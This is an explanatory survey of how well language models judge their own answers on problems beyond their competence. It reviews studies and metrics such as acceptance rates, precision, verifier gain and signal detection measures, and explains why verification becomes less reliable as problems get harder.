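# Self-verification by language models on problems beyond their competence

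## What self-verification is and why hard problems test it

A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage, one word or piece of a word at a time. In self-verification, someone shows the model a question and the answer it has just given, and asks whether the answer is correct. The model may reply with only "correct" or "incorrect", or write out some reasoning before its verdict. It is not shown the right answer, so its verdict has to draw on the same training that produced its original answer.

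How much such a verdict is worth depends a good deal on the question. If a model is asked which whole number x makes x³ − 7x equal to 36 and answers 4, anyone can check the answer by substituting 4 for x, which gives 64 − 28 = 36. An answer of 5 would have given 90 instead. Finding the 4 takes trial and error or some algebra, but checking it takes a few seconds of arithmetic and doesn't require knowing how to solve the equation.

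Now suppose a model is asked what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and it answers 1494. The model can't check this answer by substituting it back into the question. A model that remembers the date can confirm it, but that model could also have answered the question. A model that doesn't remember the date can judge little except how plausible 1494 looks, and it probably looks plausible, since the same model produced it.

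The solver is the model that produces an answer, called a candidate, and the verifier is the model that judges it. In self-verification, one model does both. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests each of 15 models in both roles, and uses "generator" for the solver. Accepting a correct candidate is a true acceptance, and accepting a wrong one is a false acceptance. A verifier can reach a true acceptance rate of 100% by accepting everything, or a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything, so neither rate means much alone.

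A language model usually has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text that somebody else supplied, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. So a model can be lenient towards its own answers without recognising them. More likely, the gap in knowledge that produced a mistake also hides it when the model checks its answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images by having six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden and no memory of the earlier exchange. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was overall and how easy each solver's errors were to miss, the odds that a verifier would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

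### Why people expect checking to be easier

The expectation that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes largely from computer science. One example is the task of colouring a network of points joined by lines, using a fixed number of colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each line once. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP, and most theorists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. Language-model researchers adopted the intuition early. For instance, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, give "verification being a simpler task than generation in general" as a reason to train verifiers.

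NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is less surprising than it sounds that checking them is easier than solving them. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more everyday examples. A finished Sudoku is much quicker to check than to fill in, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it.

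Even when answers to a problem are easier to check than to find, a particular model may not check better than it solves, because a quick method of checking only helps a model that uses it and carries it out correctly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) argue that if a model works mostly by retrieving something that resembles what it has seen before, a problem's formal difficulty should hardly matter to its performance. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, arithmetic expressions that all equalled 24 and asked whether each one did. GPT-4 calculated the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some expressions even after calculating their value correctly.

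### What the check is for

The oldest use of verification is filtering. A model's output varies between attempts, so it can try a problem many times and a verifier can pick which attempt to keep. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this extensively, using a single model to write and check proofs. For each competition problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 separate analyses of each one, then revised the best proofs using the analyses. It repeated this process for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

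Self-verification is also used in training. To improve a model, a developer needs to know which of its answers were good, and human judgements are expensive. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, add that human labels may carry little information in areas where models already outdo people, and that the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to ask. That leaves the model's own judgement. The developer samples many answers, has the model score them, and trains on the ones it scores well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists related methods, including rewards based on a majority vote over the model's answers or on its confidence. Shao and colleagues started from proofs that mathematicians had scored, but in their last two rounds of training automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than in filtering,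 because the model then learns from the error.

The check can also help a human reviewer decide where to look. In *QED* (2026), a system of cooperating models wrote proofs for 18 research projects in mathematics, and a verifier running on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidates. Experts read those 17 and accepted them all, though this doesn't show how many of the other 197 were sound. Results on everyday questions are more mixed. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having the same model check its answers helped identify the trustworthy ones on one set of science questions. However, much of the advantage disappeared when the check was compared with better scores that need only a single pass, and the check was unstable where the model's errors were fluent falsehoods.

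Reviewers need the check most when they cannot solve the problem themselves. If they doubt the verdict on a school arithmetic problem, they can do the sum, so the verifier saves them some time at most. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole exercise. Their practical worry is that people have too little attention to keep up with sorting good results from bad. Writing a proof in a formal language removes part of the difficulty, because a small trusted program can check every step. But El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, notes that an expert still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the original question meant. Most of what people ask of models has no formal version. The speaker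 in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find the bugs in it, but if another model points to a suspected bug, they can confirm it much more easily.

Hard problems also make a verifier's acceptances less reliable, even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 450 correct and 50 wrong, so nine in ten of the answers it accepts are right. If the problem is beyond the solver's competence, meaning one that its attempts almost never get right, perhaps only 10 of the 1,000 are correct. The same verifier then accepts 9 correct candidates and 99 wrong ones, so eleven in twelve of the answers it accepts are wrong.

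### From trained verifiers to self-critique

The first influential verifiers were separate networks. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 8,500 school word problems, had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They trained a second network on those marks. On a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the second network ranked highest, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Beyond 400 solutions per problem, accuracy began to fall, probably because a longer search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. Verifiers much smaller than the solver still worked well, so the researchers suspected that verifiers relied on fairly coarse cues.

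Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model check its own answers instead of using a second network. After the model answered a question, they showed it the answer, asked "true or false?", and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, short programs and a word-completion task. Showing the model several of its own attempts first helped. For example, a model asked to name the third president of the United States might see Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington before judging whether Monroe was right. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when it rated them above 50% than they were overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The researchers took this to mean that checking improves faster than answering. They also found that models of every size were better at telling right answers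 from wrong ones when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones.

Several groups then let models act on their own criticism and reported that this raised accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the reported gain to a flaw in the experiments, which used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. With the answer key, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on the school word problems. Without it, GPT-4 fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 figures are based on 200 questions, and the drop depended on the prompt's wording. A plainer request to verify the answer lowered the related GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by only half a point. Still, every model they tried lost accuracy, and they concluded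 that models could not properly judge their own reasoning. But self-correction is a harder test than self-verification, because the model must also produce a better answer.

Stechly and colleagues tested those abilities separately on puzzles whose answers an ordinary program can check. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate query asked GPT-4 to check it. If the check found the solution wrong, GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were the game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24), graph colouring, Blocksworld (plan the moves that restack some blocks) and a "mystery" version of Blocksworld with the names of the actions disguised.

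| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking itself | Solved with a program checking | Correct candidates GPT-4 rejected | Wrong candidates GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

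Self-checking made results worse on three of the four tasks, on two of them because GPT-4 rejected almost every valid solution and then replaced it with a worse one. Graph colouring solutions are about as easy to check as any, so this is strong evidence against judging a model's ability to check solutions by the problem's difficulty. Detailed criticism mattered little. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times and used a program to pick out any correct answer, it did about as well as with feedback, or better, on every task except Blocksworld.

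*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier workshop study from the same group, seems to show the opposite fault. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid Blocksworld plans, or 84%, compared with 18.6% in the table. Much of the difference probably comes from which plans the study counted. It scored GPT-4's verdict on the last plan in each loop, and the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so most of the plans counted were ones GPT-4 had accepted.

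These results apply to the models and prompts of their time. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, retested Blocksworld with models from October 2024 and a prompt that stated the conditions for each move and told the model to check the moves in order. Self-critique with no outside checker raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3%. The much smaller Gemma 2 gained nothing on the same task.

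In these early studies, all on simple puzzles, one verifier accepted too much, another rejected too much, and a third worked once it had proper instructions. They do not settle whether false acceptance rises as problems get harder. A model that cannot solve a problem could still recognise a wrong solution, as with the equation at the start, though many people assume otherwise and so expect false acceptance to rise. It is also unclear whether checking falls behind solving as models grow. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that checking improved faster than solving as models grew, but three years later Shao and colleagues had to train their verifier repeatedly to keep it ahead of the solver.

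## Set up the test and choose the measure

The choice of which answers to count can change a study's result a great deal, as it probably did in the two studies of GPT-4 on Blocksworld. This choice matters more on harder problems, where correct answers are scarce and a handful of them can decide the result. Zhou and colleagues have published one of the fuller procedures. They tested 15 models on 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model attempted every problem many times, so the researchers could measure how often it succeeded. They then sorted the problems by difficulty, drew right and wrong answers to each, asked every model to judge those answers, and compared the judgments with the reference answers.

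### How often the model solves the problem

Each model made 64 attempts at each problem, with enough sampling randomness that the attempts differed. The pass rate is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the reference. If it found no match, the researchers tried other matching programs and two language models that could see the reference, since a correct answer in an unusual format would otherwise count as wrong. On hard problems, marking wrong answers as correct does more harm than marking correct answers as wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and the grading also marks one wrong answer in 100 as correct, about half of the answers marked correct are wrong.

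A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. With a true pass rate of 1%, it would fail all 64 more than half the time, and with a rate of 4.6%, about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 1% to that one-in-twenty standard takes about 300 attempts. Results that level off don't show that the remaining problems are beyond the model either, as Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 500 software-repair tasks from real projects. The model produced at least one correct fix for 79.0% of the tasks in eight attempts and for 79.2% in 16, but some of the remaining tasks may just need many more attempts. So "beyond competence" means that the pass rate is below some bound, which depends on the number of attempts.

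Multiple-choice questions need a different standard. Guessing among four options gives a pass rate of 25%, so a model with no knowledge of the subject can look fairly competent. A pass rate near zero on such a question means that something is drawing the model to a wrong option, since guessing would give a higher rate.

### Which problems count as hard

Zhou and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the average pass rate of all 15 models, which gives every model the same set of hard problems. That suits comparisons between models, but a problem that is hard on average may be manageable for the strongest model. On mathematics problems with an average pass rate between 20% and 30%, Qwen3-32B, one of the stronger models, had a pass rate of about 60%. Its verdicts on those problems are therefore poor evidence of how well it verifies its answers to problems beyond its competence.

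Sorting problems by the model's own pass rate solves this, but it gives each model a different hard set, with harder problems for stronger models. A tester can calculate and report both measures from the same attempts.

Sorting problems by the model's own pass rate leaves no correct answers to show the verifier for the most interesting problems, those with no correct attempt. One way to avoid this is to sort the problems using half of the attempts and draw the candidate answers from the other half. Some problems with no success in the first 32 attempts will have one or two in the next 32, and those correct answers are at the very edge of what the model can do.

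In ordinary use nobody has the reference answers, so people need some other sign of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also tried measuring how much eight answers to each problem from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, disagreed. They divided the entropy of the answers by its maximum, so the score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. The study's main findings on difficulty held when this score replaced the average pass rate.

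A model can agree with itself and be wrong, especially when it has few options to choose from. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, five times per question in each of three runs. All five answers were the same in 520 of the 594 resulting sets, but only 283 of the first answers were correct. Of the 311 wrong first answers, at most 74 can come from the split sets, so at least 237 sets were unanimous and wrong. A disagreement score would have put all of those among the easiest problems.

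### Which answers the verifier sees

From each set of 64 attempts, Zhou and colleagues drew four right and four wrong answers where they could. If a problem had fewer than four right answers, they kept all of them and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. Without this balancing, most right answers would come from easy problems and most wrong ones from hard problems, so a verifier could score well just by recognising which problems are easy. To compare solvers of different strength, they kept only problems that every solver had got right at least once. This is fair to the solvers, but it leaves out the problems that the weaker ones never solve.

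If the model produces too few correct solutions of its own, a tester can add some from a stronger model or a textbook. These test whether the model recognises a correct solution, but they may look unlike anything it would write. The results belong in a separate column from its verdicts on its own correct answers.

A model can also reach a right answer by luck, without a sound argument. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways this happens. In one example, a model calculated x as −5 when it should have been 5, but the question only asked for the absolute value. In another, it wrote several confused steps and then gave x = 1003 with no justification. Lucky answers make up a larger share of correct answers when real solutions are rare. If a model gets a problem right by luck in 1% of attempts and solves it properly in half, about one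 in 50 of its correct answers is lucky. If it instead solves the problem properly in one attempt in 200, about two-thirds of its correct answers are lucky.

A verifier that rejects a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is flawed has judged well, but the rejection lowers its true acceptance rate. That rate can therefore fall on the hardest problems even if the verifier judges just as well there. General-purpose models may be the most affected. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that they reached correct answers through flawed reasoning much more often than specialised mathematics models did on AIME, a difficult American school competition.

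The remedy is to tell the verifier whether it is judging the final answer or the argument, and to have someone read a sample of the correct answers it rejects. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) did this in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*. Of the 50 rejections they read, 41 were mistaken, 8 were defensible on a stricter reading, and 1 probably pointed to an error in the reference label. But people had already confirmed every step of those solutions, so defensible rejections are likely to be more common in a test that marks only final answers.

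Wrong candidates need similar care, because a verifier will reject "Banana" as the French capital far more readily than "London" (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre 2026, *The Future of Facts*). A test of self-verification should use the wrong answers the model itself gives, in the same proportions. If 40 of a model's 60 wrong attempts end in the same number, that number should make up two-thirds of the wrong candidates.

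### Asking for the verdict

The verdict should come from a fresh context containing only the problem and the candidate. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three models check worked mathematics solutions, either just after checking and repairing a solution to a different problem or just after an unrelated task of about the same length. After the repair, the models rejected a smaller share of the correct solutions than after the unrelated task, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and wording. They also missed slightly more errors than they did with no earlier exchange. The shift helped in this case because most of their rejections had been mistaken. But it was unintended, and one of two models that the researchers had set aside beforehand, because it barely responded to changes in wording, shifted the other way.

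The wording of the request and the form of the verdict can also change the result. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tried five versions of the same request and found more than once that the version they had chosen in advance was unrepresentative. Song and colleagues first scored answers by the probability that a model gave to the word "Correct". For some medium-sized models, filtering by this score either did not improve accuracy or reduced it. When models wrote out their reasoning before scoring, filtering helped at every medium or large size. If a test finds that a model can't check answers, the cause may only be the way the model was asked.

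Sometimes a model runs out of tokens while reasoning and gives no verdict. Zhou and colleagues count each missing verdict as half an acceptance. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) discard outputs with no final answer. Discarding is safe only if verdicts are missing at random, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that theirs were not, so the results should at least include the number of missing verdicts at each level of difficulty.

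### Inspecting an answer or solving again

A model asked to check an answer can inspect it, for example by substituting a proposed solution into an equation, or solve the problem again and see whether the two answers match. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 competition math problems. The last two columns below are averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Correct answers accepted, solving again | Correct answers accepted, inspecting | Wrong answers accepted, solving again | Wrong answers accepted, inspecting | Balanced accuracy, solving again | Balanced accuracy, inspecting |
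|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 77.3% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 90.2% | 76.2% | 32.6% | 30.0% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% | 82.8% | 43.3% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 75.4% |

Solving again made every model more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. For two of the three models, it barely changed how well they told right from wrong. Ma and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which is 14 to 16 points higher for solving again than for inspecting. However, Llama's overall accuracy when inspecting is 65.7%, lower than its accuracy on both correct answers (77.3%) and wrong ones (78.2%). An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so the overall figure must include other checks, probably of later, revised answers.

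Ma and colleagues suspect that a model that solves a problem again is still swayed by the candidate answer it was shown. A verifier that starts afresh should accept a correct candidate only when its own new answer is correct, so its true acceptance rate should be about the same as its pass rate. On a problem beyond its competence, it should therefore reject almost every correct candidate, and it should accept a wrong candidate when it repeats the mistake. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some verifiers did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions with three options. A verifier that always picks a wrong option never accepts the right one and accepts a wrong one half the time, because there are only two wrong options, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

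Telling a model to check a solution without solving the problem again only partly works. In samples of 100 checks, GPT-4o did this 26 times when left to choose its method and 44 times when instructed. An earlier GPT-4, which followed the instruction most often of the four models, went from 32 to 61. A tester therefore has to read some of the models' explanations to know which method the scores measure.

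A tester can also compare the model's verdicts with a baseline that needs only the attempts already collected. The baseline accepts any attempt whose answer matches the model's most common answer to that problem. If the verdicts do no better, asking for them has added nothing. On the harder problems of a mathematics benchmark, Sunkaraneni and colleagues beat this kind of majority vote by a wide margin, using a mixture of verdicts and head-to-head comparisons between answers.

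### Acceptance rates and raw accuracy

The true acceptance rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, and a verifier that guesses scores 50%. None of these measures depends on how many of the candidates are correct.

Most measures other than the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) depend on the solver's accuracy p, the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose, for example, that a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6.

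| Measure | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Raw accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 85% | 65% | 45% |
| Raw accuracy of always giving the likelier verdict | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Precision (share of accepted answers that are correct) | 93% | 60% | 14% |

At p = 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 answers are correct. The verifier accepts 90 of them and 540 of the 900 wrong ones, so 90 of the 630 accepted answers, or about 14%, are right. On easy problems, 93% of the answers it accepts are right, and a user who had seen only those results might reasonably come to rely on it. The percentage falls on hard problems because more of the answers are wrong, even though the verifier still accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates.

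Raw accuracy is misleading here. At p = 0.1, a rule that rejects everything scores 90%, twice as much as the verifier, but never delivers an answer. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always giving the more likely verdict. Where one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier must then get more than 90% of its verdicts right to score above zero. Raw accuracy also doesn't distinguish accepting wrong answers from rejecting correct ones. *OSReward* (2026) tested models as judges of whether a computer task had been completed, and found a large group that accepted almost everything, including failures, and a smaller group that was strict.

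A test with equal numbers of right and wrong candidates would show a precision of 60% for this verifier, whatever problems the solver faces in practice. This test measures TPR and FPR well, but the tester then has to combine them with the real value of p.

### Precision and verifier gain

Precision divides the correct candidates accepted by all the candidates accepted:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

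Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus p. It is the improvement a user would get if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Putting both terms over the same denominator leaves p·TPR − p·(p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR) on top, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR). So:

gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The gain is positive only if the verifier accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones. The factor p(1 − p) makes the gain small when p is near 0 or 1, because there are few errors to remove when the solver is nearly always right and few correct answers to find when it is nearly always wrong. For the verifier in the table, the gain is 3 points at p = 0.9, 10 points at p = 0.5, 4 points at p = 0.1 and half a point at p = 0.01.

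Dividing the top and bottom by FPR shows that, for a given solver, only the ratio of TPR to FPR matters. A verifier that accepts 9% of correct candidates and 6% of wrong ones has the same gain as one that accepts 90% and 60%, although the solver has to make ten times as many attempts to get an answer accepted. On hard problems the ratio has to be very large. If the solver is right one time in 100, the ratio must be 99 for half of the accepted answers to be right. With a TPR of 90%, that requires an FPR below 1%, and a tester would need to see the verifier reject more than 300 wrong candidates in a row to be confident of it.

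Lu and colleagues tested the formula in practice by pairing 12 solvers with 12 verifiers and letting each solver try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. Predicted and actual gains agreed better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts. On a hard problem, a solver may take hundreds of attempts to produce an answer that a strict verifier accepts.

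Precision over a whole problem set can exceed accuracy even when the verifier can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on any single problem. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 90% and half have 10%, and the verifier accepts every answer to the easy ones and none to the hard ones. Precision over the whole set is then 90% against an accuracy of 50%, but further attempts at a problem would never help. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by calculating precision for each problem separately and then averaging. The figure for the whole set is still useful for deciding which answers to trust, but not for choosing between several attempts at the same problem.

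### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

TPR and FPR both mix a verifier's ability to tell right from wrong with its general readiness to accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It supposes that the observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which z converts a rate into standard deviations (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1):

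d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ · (z(TPR) + z(FPR))

Here d′ is the distance between the evidence for correct and for wrong candidates, and c is the position of the threshold. A c of zero is neutral, and a negative c means the verifier is biased towards accepting. The verifier in the table has a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77.

Two other verifiers can be compared with this one. One accepts 70% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, and the other accepts 40% and 10%. All three have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong, but at p = 0.1 their precision is 14%, 21% and 31% respectively. Making a verifier stricter can therefore double its precision on hard problems without improving its judgment, though it also rejects more correct answers. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference between the most lenient verifier and the strictest, because both score 65%.

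Changes to the prompt often move c and leave d′ roughly where it was. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were written by AI, and varied the share of AI texts that the prompt told them to expect. Raising that share from 20% to 80% shifted c in all 14 comparisons where the models weren't already giving the same answer to nearly everything, but shifted d′ in only 3. The effect of an earlier repair in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's test looks similar. The models leaned further towards accepting in all 15 combinations, with no detectable change in d′, although the test could only have picked up a fairly large one. So a prompt that says "most of these answers are wrong" will change a verifier's measured acceptance rates, and a difference in FPR between two studies may only reflect their prompts.

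*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses signal detection theory to break performance into components, without claiming that language models work this way internally. The formulas assume that the evidence has the same spread for right and wrong candidates, and they fail when a verifier accepts all or none of a group, because z is then infinite. This often happens on hard problems, where there may be only four correct candidates.

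The usual correction is to add half an acceptance to the count and one to the number of candidates. Four acceptances out of four then become 90%, and 40 out of 40 become 99%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of people rather than models. With very few correct candidates, the correction largely determines d′, so it's better to report the raw counts.

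The meaning of c also depends on what a study treats as the signal. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) follows the convention used here, so a lower c means a stronger tendency to accept. Mazaheri and Mazaheri treat an error as the signal, so a higher c in their results means a stronger tendency to accept, and a "false alarm" means rejecting a correct solution.

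### Three quantities called a gap

Suppose a solver has a 10% pass rate on every problem and makes eight attempts at each, and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6 judges the attempts. The gap between solving and checking is 4 percentage points by one common definition, 43 by another, and 55 by a third.

The 4 points are what Song and colleagues call the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of a model's answers after they are filtered or reweighted by a verifier's scores, minus their accuracy before. When the verdicts are yes or no and the accepted answers are kept, this gap is the same as verifier gain. A wide gap here is good because it means the check helps.

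Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. They do this because a solver with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point. For the verifier in the example, the relative gap is 5% at p = 0.1, 20% at p = 0.5 and 31% at p = 0.9. It rises with the solver's accuracy although the verifier stays the same, so it can grow from one model to the next even if the larger model is no better a judge.

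If each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 57%, but an answer picked at random from those the verifier accepts is right only 14% of the time. The 43-point difference is the selection shortfall. A wide shortfall means the model often produces correct answers that are not selected. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured much smaller shortfalls. Their system of repeated verdicts and comparisons picked a correct fix for 76.4% of the software tasks, when 79.0% had one among the eight attempts. On the harder mathematics problems, it picked a correct answer for 71.2%, when 75.0% had one. They also report the share of the possible improvement over a single attempt that the system achieved, which was 78% for software and 85% for mathematics.

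A small shortfall may mean little, because the shortfall is zero whenever none of the attempts is right. Of the software tasks that the system still failed, 89% had no correct fix among the eight attempts. On GPQA, a perfect judge could have improved on the first answer in only 18 of the 594 sets. A language model acting as the judge chose a correct answer in 5 of those sets, but replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 15 others.

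The 55-point gap is verification accuracy (65%) minus solving accuracy (10%). Davidson and colleagues study a gap of this kind for facts that a model can confirm but can't yet produce. The two accuracies are on different scales, because a model that knows nothing gets about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones. Guessing alone therefore produces a gap of about 50 points. TPR minus FPR is fairer to compare with solving accuracy, because it's 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. In the example it is 30%, which shrinks the gap to 20 points. Even then, the gap widens both when the verifier improves and when the solver gets worse, so a larger gap isn't necessarily better or worse.

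## Measure how acceptance changes with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues ran the best controlled test so far of how acceptance changes with difficulty. As problems got harder, most of their models rejected more correct answers when verifying, but the share of wrong answers they accepted neither rose nor fell consistently. Many people expect a model to accept more of its own wrong answers on harder problems.

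The problems came from 12 benchmarks. Eight contain a total of 2,347 mathematics problems, from school word problems to competition questions. One has 1,196 college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. The other three have 901 questions on logic and graduate-level science, with three or four options each, which the researchers group as language reasoning. Fourteen of the 15 models have downloadable weights and between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and the other is GPT-4o. Each model wrote an explanation before each verdict. It judged answers from all 15 models, so only about one in 15 was its own.

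In all three subjects, the true acceptance rate rose steadily from the hardest quarter of problems to the easiest. The trend held whether the researchers pooled all the verdicts or calculated a rate for each problem. For wrong answers, the direction of the trend in acceptance differed from model to model.

Rejecting correct answers matters more on hard problems because the solver produces so few of them. Suppose a solver gets two right answers in 200 attempts. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers will miss both on about one such problem in 100. If it accepts only 60%, it will miss both on about one problem in six, and all the answers it accepts for that problem will be wrong.

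### Why verifiers reject correct answers

Verifiers often check an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. GPT-4o did this on a probability problem that the 15 models solved 7.5% of the time on average. Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got it right. GPT-4o reasoned that Bob had to return the same ball Alice had given him, put the probability at 1/5, and marked the correct answer wrong.

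To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations for 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and look for cases where GPT-4o had tried to solve the problem itself and made a mistake. These cases became more common as problems got harder, and they made up 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on the hard problems.

That figure is rough and comes from a single verifier. Under the instructions, even a partial claim about the right answer counted as an attempt to solve the problem, and any false statement counted as a mistake, so some of the 39.1% may not involve a wrong final answer. The other wrongful rejections, about 60%, don't have this explanation. Some of them may be reasonable objections to flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, since the instructions told the verifier to look for any mistakes and the researchers marked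 only the final result.

A few rejections may also come from doubtful reference answers. In one example from the study, the premises state that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether one can infer that they are reptiles. The reference answer is "Uncertain", because nothing in the premises rules out an animal being both. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Uncertain", and Qwen2.5-72B rejected this, arguing that the answer should be "No". Many careful readers would also answer "No". Questions like this tend to have low pass rates because most models miss the reference answer, so they are concentrated among the hard problems and lower the true acceptance rate there.

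### Stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch

How often a verifier accepted wrong answers depended strongly on which model had written them. To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every verifier accepted more wrong answers from stronger solvers. Verifiers accepted only slightly more correct answers when the solver was strong.

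Weak solvers tend to make mistakes that are easy to see. GPT-4.1-mini searched wrong answers from all 15 models for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, and found fewer of these flaws from stronger solvers.

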